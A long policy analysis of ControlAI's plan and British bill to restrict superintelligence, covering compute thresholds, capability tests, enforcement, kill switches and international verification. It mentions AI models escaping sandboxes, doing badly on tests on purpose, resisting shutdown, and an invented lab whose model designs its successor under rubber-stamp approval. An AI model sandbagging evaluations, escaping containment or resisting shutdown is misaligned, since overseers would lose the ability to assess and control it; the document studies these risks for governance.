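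Cloud customers can escape notice even more simply by renting a little computing power from each of 20 providers, much as people split a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. Each provider can then honestly report nothing unusual. Checks on customers help against this only if the regulator pools the providers' records. The brief doesn't require this, although the requirement would be easy to add.

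I think Miotti is right that distributed training is manageable for now, as long as the cap and the compute licence apply to all the compute one owner controls.

### Computing at the time of use

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it think for longer. OpenAI's o1, which came out a few weeks before the plan, was an early example, and Miotti conceded in the interview that a measure of training computation doesn't capture this well. Docker asked whether the whole approach would be invalidated if thinking time turned out to be a better use of chips than training. Miotti said this would challenge the approach but not invalidate it.

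Generating one word-piece takes about two operations per weight. A model with 100 billion weights that generates 10,000 word-pieces of reasoning before it answers therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, far below 10²⁵. But if it gives a billion such answers a day, its owner uses 10²⁵ FLOP every five days without needing a training licence. It is also unclear how to count the practice attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, which involves both running the model and training it. A regulator who left these attempts out would miss much of the computation used to make a modern model.

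The compute licence works better, because it depends on the speed of the hardware regardless of its use. But its threshold, which looks strict for training, is lax for running models. At 10% of its full speed, a facility just below 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could generate around 50,000 word-pieces a second with the same model. That is enough for 2,500 copies, each writing 20 word-pieces a second, which is faster than anyone types. A group that had stolen or downloaded a dangerous model could run as many copies as an organisation has staff, all on unlicensed hardware. The breakout time of 7.9 years would not apply, because somebody else had already trained the model.

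### Better algorithms

The most serious problem is that the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling. One commenter, who wrote the essay *A Path to Human Autonomy*, named this as the plan's main weakness in a comment on the launch post by Miotti and colleagues. The commenter wrote that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily block progress in algorithms.

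ControlAI's own writers Leahy and Alfour now agree that better algorithms have mattered about as much as larger scale. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, and that an equivalent now costs about $73. They use this to argue against a ban on new data centres, because existing ones could run ever more powerful models. The same argument applies equally to a fixed computing threshold.

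The cost has fallen by a factor of nearly 600 in the roughly seven years since GPT-2 came out in 2019, or about 2.5 times a year. Some of that came from cheaper hardware, which doesn't reduce the number of operations, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the gains may not all carry over to large models. If, more cautiously, better algorithms halve the operations needed each year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the licence threshold. After ten years it would take about 10²² FLOP, and the facility with 100 chips would finish in under three days.

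A violator can break out sooner by waiting for better methods before starting. Starting today in the facility just under the compute threshold, a violator needs 7.9 years. On a fairly mild assumption about progress, one who waits two and a half years needs only another 1.4 years, and so finishes after 3.9 years in total. On that assumption, the 7.9-year figure is about twice the actual breakout time.

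The obvious remedy is to lower the thresholds. ControlAI's brief gives this job to an AI Safety Board, and *Taking control* would have given it to the international body. *Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fixed thresholds will always go out of date, and that the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may already miss models that become risky through efficient design or more computing at the time of use. A board that can change the thresholds avoids part of this problem. But if it halved them every year, the facility threshold would fall to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s after ten years, which is the speed of a good gaming graphics card. With half of the 20 years still to go, the board would have to choose between thresholds that no longer stopped anything and thresholds that covered home computers. It would also face constant pressure to raise the thresholds, as Miotti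 himself did between 2023 and the brief.

Miotti addressed this kind of objection in the interview, though he was not replying to the commenter. He said the plan includes behavioural bans for this reason, and that computing thresholds are one layer of defence. The bans on AI that improves AI and AI that breaks out are meant to apply under any paradigm, even if a breakthrough makes today's thresholds meaningless.

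This answers only part of the objection, because the self-improvement ban leaves human researchers free to find better algorithms, and people discovered nearly all of those that reduced GPT-2's cost. A commenter under *AI 2040 Plan A*, a 2026 post about a later slowdown plan, also objects to relying on giant data centres, and proposes vetting AI researchers as if for secret work and making it a serious crime to spread what they know. This would drastically slow AI research, which the commenter regards as most of the point. ControlAI's plan includes nothing so harsh, so its thresholds become less effective as researchers improve algorithms.

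### The remote-worker test

The plan has a second trigger, meant to catch a model that is far more capable than its training computation suggests. Governments would test AI systems on the same tasks as remote workers, people who do their jobs entirely through a computer. If a system did better than the workers, the law would treat it as having crossed the computing threshold. The brief reduces this to a passing mention of "general intelligence benchmarks" beside the computing thresholds.

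Docker liked the idea because the test might happen through the market, as AI systems started to win contracts on freelance websites. Miotti wanted governments to formalise it, with economists doing careful studies. He thought AI researchers had spent too long making tests that were hard for AI, which show only how one AI compares with another. Docker had mentioned Dan Hendrycks, who was then putting together an extremely hard exam. A year later Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, helped create a test much closer to what Miotti had in mind.

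The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development, and represents over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The main score is the automation rate, which Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

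The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by mid-2026, about twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Companies have released stronger models since.

ControlAI hasn't said what score would count as outperforming remote workers, but 50% is a natural choice, because two equally good professionals would each match or beat the other at least half the time. Fable 5 scored far below that. But the odds of the best AI matching the professional rose more than sevenfold in the eight months between the two scores. At that rate, the odds would be even, which means a score of 50%, after another six or seven months, around the start of 2027. Two scores are too few for a reliable forecast, and I wouldn't plan a law around this one, but a government that wanted to use this test would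 need to have it ready soon.

A high score would not prove that AI could replace the workers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a real job is finding out what the client wants and keeping track of it for months. For ControlAI's purposes, a misleadingly low score would be worse. The index is full of design, audio and animation, so a model could be superb at AI research and still score low because its architectural drawings were bad. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August suggests that AI may already be further along in that work than in freelance work generally, although that figure and the index score measure different things. A test meant to warn of an intelligence explosion should give extra weight to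 skills that could cause one, such as AI research.

The remote-worker test also comes late because it needs a finished model, whereas a developer can work out its training computation in advance. By the time a small model turns out to be better than the professionals, its developer has already trained it without a licence and perhaps published the weights. The law would have to require developers to test models trained with well below 10²⁵ FLOP before releasing them, and it would also have to account for models that do badly on purpose.

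*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* reports that Anthropic's proposed framework takes a similar direction, replacing a computing threshold with a capability test as training gets cheaper. That order seems right, since a count of operations is easy to apply now but will become a less reliable measure of capability every year.

The threshold for a licence is too high. A model that beat remote workers across the board would need a licence under the test, but the brief also forbids any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, so the regulator would probably have to ban the model instead of licensing it. Licences are only useful for models below the level at which the ban applies. If the regulator had required a licence at an automation rate of 10%, Fable 5 would have needed one in mid-2026 and Opus 4.8 would not, and the regulator would still have had some room to refuse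 the next model before it reached that level.

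## How a breach would be detected and punished

Developers and data centres would need licences only once they reached a certain size, but the self-improvement ban would apply to weak models as well as strong ones from the first day of the law. A regulator could enforce the ban without waiting for a test result or an accident.

### What sets each rule off

The plan combines standing bans, which forbid certain conduct regardless of what AI can currently do, with rules that apply only after a trigger. A trigger can be an amount of computing, a test score or an incident. ControlAI's brief on national regulation uses both approaches.

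| Rule | What sets it off | Does it wait for a milestone? |
|---|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | One AI system improving or developing another | No |
| No unbounded AIs | Developing or deploying a system without a safety case | No |
| No environmental breakout | The ability to escape (general brief) or an actual escape (British brief) | No in the general brief; yes in the British one |
| No superintelligent AIs | A system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | Yes, a capability |
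| Training and compute licences | A number of operations, or a speed | Yes, a quantity |
| Remote-worker test | A better result than the workers' | Yes, a capability |
| Order to shut down a model | The regulator's judgement | The brief names no milestone |

Breakout has two entries because the two briefs word the rule slightly differently. The general brief says that systems "must not be able to escape", while ControlAI's British version says that they "must not escape". Under the British wording, a regulator who found a flaw in a sandbox could not call it a breach until a model escaped through it.

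In practice, the ban on superintelligence would take effect only at some level of general intelligence, though it reads like a standing ban. Nobody has set that level, because there is no agreed test for general intelligence.

A standing ban doesn't depend on anyone spotting the right moment to act. A ban triggered by a capability test might fail because a model does badly on purpose, and one triggered by an incident might come after the harm was done. But the brief has no transition period, so companies that now use older models to help build new ones would be in breach as soon as the ban took effect.

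ControlAI has since drafted a much more detailed law for Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* noted. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) gave the date as 8 September. The bill came two years after the plan and differs from it in places, but it settles many enforcement questions that the brief leaves open.

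The bill makes "automated AI research and development" a crime if the AI acts with "material autonomy". An AI does so if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The work is therefore legal if a person approves them before each stage, which is far more lenient than Miotti's rule that one model may not considerably help to build the next. But the bill is stricter about AI that designs chips for AI, which it covers and Miotti left out in 2024.

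This is still a standing ban, but it would take effect after a delay. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the minister must also specify automated research in regulations, and the bill sets no deadline for that.

The bill's main triggers are four "precursor skills", each exercised without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. If a developer's work has materially improved one of these skills, the court presumes a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. The minister can also issue an emergency direction when a skill approaches a dangerous level, even if the company has broken no rule. Since the newest models find and exploit security flaws by themselves, the leading companies could face both provisions early.

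### The regulator and its powers

ControlAI wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes, which test models and give advice, into independent regulators with legal powers. An AI Safety Board would define the thresholds and capabilities that matter for licensing, and could order a model or an application to be shut down. A Scientific Advisory Group would tell the board about new abilities, risks and safety methods, but would have no powers of its own. The brief doesn't say who appoints the board, who can dismiss its members or where a company could appeal.

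The sanctions get milder from the plan to the general brief to the British brief. The plan calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" who can stop a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently, have teams fired and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets, though an auction would need care because the most valuable asset might be the forbidden model. The general brief keeps the removal of licences, the deletion of AI systems and criminal proceedings. The British brief omits the sentence containing these three, which leaves the licensing system and the board's power to order a shutdown. It also puts the regulator, which it calls "independent", under the science and technology department, which is responsible for promoting the AI industry.

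The bill replaces the independent regulator with the Home Secretary, who may delegate the regulator's powers to a public authority but remains responsible for how that authority uses them. A minister answers to Parliament and can act quickly, but may also hesitate to close a laboratory that the prime minister recently praised. Regulators are usually made independent to protect them from that kind of pressure.

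Under the bill, a person convicted of automated AI research faces up to life in prison, the same maximum as for building superintelligence. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court may add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continues.

A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the probability of conviction exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a company with a turnover of £2 billion breaks the ban for six weeks. The largest possible fine is £200 million plus about £11.5 million in daily fines. If the company puts its chance of conviction at one in five, the expected cost is about £42 million, and a better model could easily be worth more than that. The threat of prison matters more here, because directors would have to serve the sentence themselves, while shareholders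 bear the cost of a fine.

### What companies and cloud providers would have to do

No regulator could watch every experiment, so much of the work would fall to the companies. Miotti called for protocols and staff training in the Future of Life Institute interview, and a training licence requires shutdown procedures. The plan also draws on the example of industries like pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where companies partly police themselves through oversight committees, review boards and compliance training.

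The bill adds compulsory precautions. Developers would have to filter their training data for material likely to improve the precursor skills, and make sure that training doesn't reward those skills. Before prescribing precautions, the minister would have to tell Parliament which threats they address and why they should work. The minister would then have to review that reasoning at least every six months. A developer who ignored the precautions would commit an offence, but the clause that sets the penalty refers to the wrong subsection, which Parliament would need to correct.

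The plan requires cloud providers to check their customers and have a way to shut down a customer's work. It also mentions hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are controls built into chips. Under the bill, the minister would designate the largest providers, which would keep a register of who rents their computing power, how much, and for what purpose "so far as is known to the provider". They would also send the government regular figures on how they divide their capacity. Every provider, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its machines to commit an offence.

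These registers suit the licensing system, because a very large training run needs a lot of hardware for weeks. They are much less useful for the self-improvement ban, because a chip does the same arithmetic whether a person or a model designed the experiment.

### An invented case

Calder, a hypothetical laboratory in London, sells access to a model called Calder 4. Over six weeks, copies of Calder 4 use rented computers to run 400 experiments on ways to train its successor, Calder 5. Every Monday a research manager approves the copies' proposals for the coming week, but one engineer suspects that the manager has stopped reading them.

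Calder holds nearly all the evidence, including the agents' transcripts, a record of which account wrote each piece of code, the experiment results, the manager's approvals and saved copies of the half-trained Calder 5. Its cloud provider knows how many chips Calder rents and that their stated purpose is "model research". The government has the provider's figures and, if Calder 5 is large enough to need a training licence, a risk plan that Calder wrote itself. Nothing the government has would lead an official to suspect a breach of the self-improvement ban.

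The case therefore depends on the engineer reporting the breach. The bill provides for an anonymous channel to a law enforcement authority, criminal penalties for retaliation, and immunity for people who report in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. But it requires immunity only from prosecution "under this Part", the part on enforcement, and the ban on automated research is in an earlier part. Anyone who takes part in an offence counts as having committed it, unless they can show that they didn't intend to, couldn't reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who had set up Calder 4's agents and reported the breach might therefore be confessing to a crime that carries a life sentence.

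The government would have six months from royal assent to create the channel, so the offence could take effect up to three months before the protection did. The brief has no provision for whistleblowers.

If the engineer reports anyway, the Home Secretary can first order Calder to preserve its records, and then authorise a "challenge inspection" if there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. The bill doesn't require a court warrant. Inspectors may enter offices but not private homes, copy records, demand explanations, and test Calder 4 without letting Calder's staff watch. If they ask Calder 4 to plan a training run and it does it well, they learn that it could have designed the experiments, but they have to read the logs to find out whether it did.

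According to the logs, staff wrote 30 of the 400 proposals and Calder 4 wrote the rest, including one that cut the cost of training by a third. One Monday, the manager approved 66 proposals in four and a half minutes, or about four seconds each.

Calder clearly breaches the brief's rule that AI systems should not "improve or develop other AI systems". It also breaches Miotti's version, because saving a third of the cost is considerable help. Calder might be acquitted under the bill, because the manager approved every proposal in advance and the bill doesn't require the person approving to read or understand anything. The bill doesn't define a "material stage" either. A prosecutor would argue that four seconds is too short to count as approval, and a court might well agree, but English courts are cautious about reading a criminal law broadly when the penalty is this heavy.

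Calder 5 could be finished long before a trial. The Home Secretary can stop the work sooner with a suspension notice, but must reasonably believe that Calder has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The second condition is difficult to meet for one mid-sized laboratory. The bill sets no maximum length for a suspension, whereas emergency directions expire after six months unless the minister reviews them and gives Parliament reasons for renewing them. The bill also provides no route of appeal against a suspension, so Calder would have to ask a court for judicial review. Under the brief, the AI Safety Board would order the shutdown and the regulator would take away Calder's licence, but the brief doesn't specify how much proof either decision needs.

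The bill leaves guilt, prison, fines and the destruction of the model to a court, but another gap in the drafting means Calder 5 might survive a conviction. The court must order the forfeiture of items used or produced in developing "an ASI system", meaning a superintelligent one, and Calder 5 is not superintelligent. The brief, by contrast, would let the regulator itself delete a developer's systems, apparently without going to court first. That would be fast, but nobody could reverse a mistake, and the deletion might destroy evidence that Calder needed for its defence.

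Neither document settles whether a regulator should also delete Calder 4, which paying customers rely on. They also don't cover the cheaper training method. If Calder's staff described it at a conference, another laboratory could lawfully use it, and the main benefit of the breach would spread through the industry while Calder was on trial.

### Who should hold the kill switch

A reader of the plan's launch post on LessWrong objected that companies would be slow to use their own kill switch, because using it would be costly and painful for them. To use invented numbers, suppose a shutdown costs a company £5 million, and leaving the system on carries a 1% chance of £2 billion of damage. The expected damage is £20 million, so the company ought to shut the system down. But if the company is worth only £200 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is £2 million and waiting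 is cheaper for it than a shutdown.

OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 is some evidence against the objection, but the company paused only after an escape, and an earlier escape had embarrassed it just weeks before. Its kill switch also failed, which would have been just as bad if a regulator had been operating it.

The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. They later added that the plan's hardware-enabled mechanisms might amount to the same thing, with the companies' own switches as a stopgap until the new chips were widespread.

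In March 2026 a cross-party group of British MPs proposed something similar in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Sobel had drafted it with ControlAI's input, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The text, UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in it. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, hold regular drills, and report on the cause of an emergency before restarting. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed premises or turned systems off themselves, the operator could go to the High Court, which could award compensation.

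The amendment would not have stopped Calder 5. It applies when an AI system has helped to compromise a computer network, resulting in a catastrophic risk. The system must also be available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain, which excludes an unreleased research model. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* emphasises that the text defines superintelligence, but the definition appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report and doesn't affect when the minister may act.

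A regulator has reasons to hesitate too. A large data centre may also run software for banks and hospitals, and a minister who shuts it down will get the blame for everything that stops working. Compensation makes the power fairer to companies, but if it comes from public funds, it gives the minister another reason to wait. It seems best to require companies to shut down dangerous systems themselves, and to let the regulator overrule a company that doesn't. A switch that officials can operate remotely also needs strong security, because a hacker who gained control of it could turn off a country's data centres.

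### The red-teaming sprint of June 2025

Apart Research, which runs short research contests on AI safety, held a policy sprint with ControlAI in June 2025 in which entrants tried to find weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*, a practice called red-teaming. Entrants wrote up their criticisms over a weekend, and reviewers commented on them. Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, gave feedback on at least one entry. ControlAI deserves credit for inviting the criticism, though a weekend is a short time to study a global plan.

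Gideon Daniel Giftson T, whose entry went through all six Phase 0 policies one by one, began by correcting definitions that seemed vague. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the summary, Giftson T also criticized the plan for not preparing for "black-swan events" (rare, extreme surprises) and for giving states too few incentives to sign the treaty. The reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and agreed about the incentives. The bill now partly addresses the complaint about surprises with preparedness plans that the government would have to rehearse every six months.

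Another entrant examined how Phase 0 would fare in China by comparing four assumptions the plan makes about enforcement with what has happened in Chinese industries such as energy, finance and technology. The entrant later expanded the work into an essay.

The study first examines the regulator's independence. In China, regulators face pressure from central government, local government and business. In the study's scenario, a regulator starts by following the treaty and then makes small concessions, such as under-reporting one training run or accepting one doubtful test, until a laboratory is well on the way to superintelligence and the regulator either doesn't know or is complicit. The precedents include failed attempts to regulate the power sector independently in the early 2000s, and the 2020 stock market flotation of the payments company Ant Group. China's two main AI regulators already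 enforce their rules in campaigns, which a 2025 report on AI safety in China described as "selective and uneven".

The author proposes giving up on independence and asking instead for competence, transparency and outside checks. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects plants alongside two Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries. The suggestion is sensible, but the comparison is a little generous. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so it chooses which plants to open to the agency. Nuclear inspectors can also count fuel rods, whereas inspectors at a laboratory like Calder would have to interpret transcripts. Lack of independence isn't only a Chinese problem either, since ControlAI's own British bill puts a politician in charge.

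The plan also assumes that national rules will be enforced locally. Chinese local officials advance their careers through growth, investment and prestige, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company from inspectors sent by Beijing. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled air monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their factories. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Local support for the AI company iFlytek in Anhui and for cloud computing centres in Guizhou may be the start of the same pattern. Cloud providers and chip suppliers depend on local officials too, so local protection would also weaken customer checks and controls built into chips.

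The study offers two remedies for this. An international body could supply local officials with equipment, training and standard procedures, which would help them and let the body see what they were doing. Central government and the Communist Party could also take a more direct role. The author cites research that links greater Party involvement to more transparent food safety regulation and more credible corporate governance, but isn't sure the lesson applies here. More central control fits badly with independent regulation, and it gives the state more power to abandon the treaty later.

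The author also doubts that companies would police themselves. Internal review boards work in Western industries partly because companies fear lawsuits, but Chinese technology companies face weaker liability, less predictable law and fierce competition on thin margins. The retailer Pinduoduo released apps that exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and its internal oversight bodies lacked the independence and technical skill to stop this. The author imagines an AI laboratory evading oversight in a similar way, by keeping each part of a project below the licensing threshold and showing auditors tidy paperwork. Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 had already come close to Western ones with far less training computation, which makes it easier to stay under a threshold.

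Technical checks could help. If chips or data centres regularly record snapshots of a model's weights during training, an inspector can compare them with the company's account of what it trained and how. But data centre operators, Chinese chipmakers and officials would have to cooperate. The author therefore suggests using the Party committees that already sit inside technology companies and research institutes. A committee that took AI safety seriously could see more than any visiting inspector, but one that wanted its company to win could help hide a breach. The study gives no reason to expect that the committees would take safety seriously.

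The study expects the biggest problem to be a change in the state's own interests. While China depends on foreign chips, it could lose access to markets and hardware by leaving the treaty. Once it can make advanced chips at scale, it would have less to lose and be more tempted to openly back a laboratory that skirts the treaty's rules. The United States could reason the same way, and either country's defection would give the other an excuse to defect. The plan deals with defection by states in Phase 1, after the treaty system is in place, which the study argues is too late.

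Besides trade restrictions, the remedies in A Narrow Path are mostly rewards. These include access to advanced chips with built-in controls, senior roles in the plan's joint international laboratory, exclusive use of the best safety-tested models, and an early promise to share the profits if anyone builds a safe and very lucrative AGI.

The author doesn't rule out China being part of a treaty. The American government and the leading companies may be a bigger obstacle at present, and a government as centralised as China's could quickly impose safety rules on its laboratories if it wanted to. The evidence is mostly analogy, since no country has yet tried to enforce a ban like this one. But if the argument about chips is right, and China has most reason to keep its promises while it still needs foreign hardware, negotiators should offer the rewards during Phase 0 of ControlAI's plan.

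## The international commission, the joint laboratory and the end of the restrictions

Such rewards require a treaty, and A Narrow Path proposes one in Phase 0, before any international body exists. Governments would agree on common red lines, so that a company could not escape one country's ban by moving its research to another. Phase 1 adds lasting institutions, because Miotti expects countries to face pressure to abandon the red lines they accepted. The four conditions for Phase 1 are that dangerous AI does not spread, that an international structure oversees it, that countries can verify one another's promises, and that members benefit from belonging.

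### The treaty on common red lines

Proposals for AI treaties usually rest on three arguments, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten set out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The supply chain for AI chips spans many countries, so no government can check compliance alone. Harm from AI would cross borders. And a state that expects its rivals to neglect safety has a reason to neglect it too.

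At least two of the plan's authors had drafted treaties before. Miotti's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), mainly proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power used in training. Scholefield and colleagues give the limit as 10²¹ FLOP, to be reviewed at a meeting in Geneva at least once a year. Tolga Bilge's draft allowed only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and banned all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both drafts are much stricter than ControlAI's later brief, which allows companies to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with a licence. Scholefield and colleagues credit James Newport as a fourth author of *A Narrow Path*. *A Narrow Path* prefers computing power to the number of weights as a measure because governments can monitor it more easily, and leaves measures of training data for later work.

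Two governments can agree on a numerical limit without trusting each other's judgement, but the ban on AI improving AI doesn't include one. The scientists' 2024 red line, which Clymer and colleagues examined, would allow one AI to improve another if people explicitly approved and helped. Miotti's stricter rule would forbid this if the AI's help was considerable, but the looser rule would be far easier to get signed. If the treaty left the wording to each parliament, one country could pass the looser rule and another the stricter one, and both could claim to respect the same red line.

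### The commission

The plan's International AI Safety Commission would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti says the commission would track how much computing power each country has, check that each country has a licensing system and enforces the safety conditions, and help countries monitor one another. National regulators would still license the companies, and the commission would mainly check governments and the data centres in their territory.

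It is much less clear what the commission could order. Miotti wants sanctions on countries that break the rules, but he says the member countries would impose them together. The IAEA has the same weakness. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where America, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. On dw2, David Wood argues that an agreement has to include both America and China, the countries most likely to produce superintelligence. If the commission also had to go to the Security Council, either country could veto sanctions against itself.

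Someone would also have to settle disputes, such as whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, suggests an adjudication mechanism for this, alongside a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a joint laboratory. Miotti described no court or voting rules in the interview, and the plan's executive summary contains neither. The summary also gives no separate computing limits for Phase 1.

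The voting rules could decide whether the big powers join. If each country had one vote, states with no AI companies could outvote America and China on what American and Chinese companies may build. Allocating votes in proportion to computing power would instead give the countries that most need inspecting control over the inspectors.

### What the commission could verify

Miotti thinks that if governments decided to cooperate, they could begin with in-person inspections, which he calls old-time monitoring. He doesn't think they should wait for better technology, which they could add later.

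Inspections are more likely to catch a violation the longer it takes. Suppose the commission visits a random 5% of the world's registered data centres every month, and always recognises a forbidden training run when it sees one. If the run takes two years, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If it takes three months, the chance is 14%. This is the main reason for wanting a long treaty breakout time. The scheme also relies heavily on the register being complete, because the commission visits only registered data centres.

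Energy use can help find unregistered data centres. A hundred thousand H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is enough for a small city and very hard to hide. But a site with 100 chips, the size at which ControlAI's brief would require a licence, draws about 140 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket. An electricity meter can't show what the chips are computing.

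Miotti's "gold standard" is a check inside the chip, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others were working on in 2024. The chip would show whether a training run was authorised, whether the developer's licence was still valid, and how much computing the run had used. In one possible design, the chip holds a secret key and a counter. A regulator sends it a signed licence for a set number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it runs, and stops at zero until another licence arrives. A licence for 10²⁰ operations would keep an H100 running at full speed for about 28 hours. Keep the Future Human makes a similar proposal, in which the hardware would report its use directly to an international agency as well as to its original custodian. Miotti thinks such chips would give governments a much better view of AI than they have of nuclear programmes.

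Only parts of this system exist in 2026. Outsiders can estimate the size of the largest data centres from satellite photographs and planning records. Nvidia's H100 and later chips can produce a signed statement about the software that controls them, a feature meant to reassure customers who rent them. This feature does not count the operations in a training run or stop the chip when a licence expires. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development were still asking for someone to develop the necessary tools. Even if suitable chips went on sale tomorrow, existing chips would keep working without these controls for years.

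No international inspectorate for data centres exists either. The nearest thing is METR's study of Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to the study but still redacted much of the evidence, and inspectors from a rival country would probably see less.

A visit is the only one of these methods that would reveal a breach of the self-improvement ban, since chips can't show who designed an experiment. Between states, the ban would depend on foreign inspectors reading a laboratory's transcripts, or on employees who report their own country's companies. A treaty could start with computing limits, which governments can already check roughly, but including the ban on AI improving AI would take much more trust.

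### How far chips resemble uranium

Miotti's first argument for copying the nuclear system is that nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses and both depend on a scarce physical material, which for AI is chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as necessary for advanced AI, easier to detect than data or algorithms, and possible to withhold from people. The computing power used to train the leading models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold. Very few companies can make the chips, so a government that wants to count them can start with those companies.

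Arms control has worked best with things that inspectors can count. The notes to Article IV of a draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the ships to be scrapped, and the START treaty of 1991, which limited America and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. A limit on chips per data centre would be a similar rule.

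But an inspector can also learn what uranium is for by measuring how enriched it is. Fuel for most power stations is less than 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while bomb material is usually about 90%. Inspecting a chip doesn't reveal its use in this way, because the same H100 can run a chatbot for customers and train a forbidden model on the same day.

The comparison with nuclear weapons no longer holds once training is over. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium for every bomb, but stolen model weights are the finished model and can be copied at almost no cost. If a company publishes the weights, nobody has to steal them. Arguello (2025), writing for a foundation that works on nuclear non-proliferation, points out that nobody can recall a published model, and that it has no kill switch that works at scale, no updates its maker can enforce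 and no central record of its users.

Miotti would forbid companies to publish the weights of sufficiently dangerous models. He argues that the risk multiplies with the number of people and countries that have access, and that some of the world's eight billion people will be terrorists. He also worries that the spread of these models would weaken a treaty, since a government that has limited its own companies will wonder why it did so if everyone else can get the same technology.

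The commission would have very little time. On 3 December 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka, who used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put the best American model of this kind, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. If a dangerous new ability spread at the same pace as Kimi's, governments would have about three months after a closed model's release to stop anyone from publishing a downloadable model that matched it, but treaties usually take years. New models also spread fast. In July 2025, half of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond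 the binary*.

The gap may be longer for particular dangers, such as hacking, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. The laboratories' unreleased models are further ahead. A rule that stopped publication at today's level would leave today's downloadable models in circulation permanently, so non-proliferation can only work for abilities that no published model has yet.

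Miotti himself names another difference. A nuclear weapon does nothing until a person uses it or has an accident with it, but AI agents take actions, so he would think of them as something like a foreign power's staff. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, makes the same distinction and adds that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, replicate or resist being shut down. An AI inspector might therefore have to consider whether a model is doing badly on a test on purpose, a problem the IAEA does not have when it inspects uranium.

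### Cooperation, war and cheating

Docker raised the usual objection that nobody can enforce international law. Miotti replied that the IAEA works "pretty well", that states have rarely used biological weapons since banning them, and that America, China and Russia all adopted a ban on human cloning even though cloning could have been valuable to them.

These precedents are weaker than he suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. America has no federal law against human cloning, although several states ban it. Governments also have much less to gain from cloning a person than they might from superintelligence.

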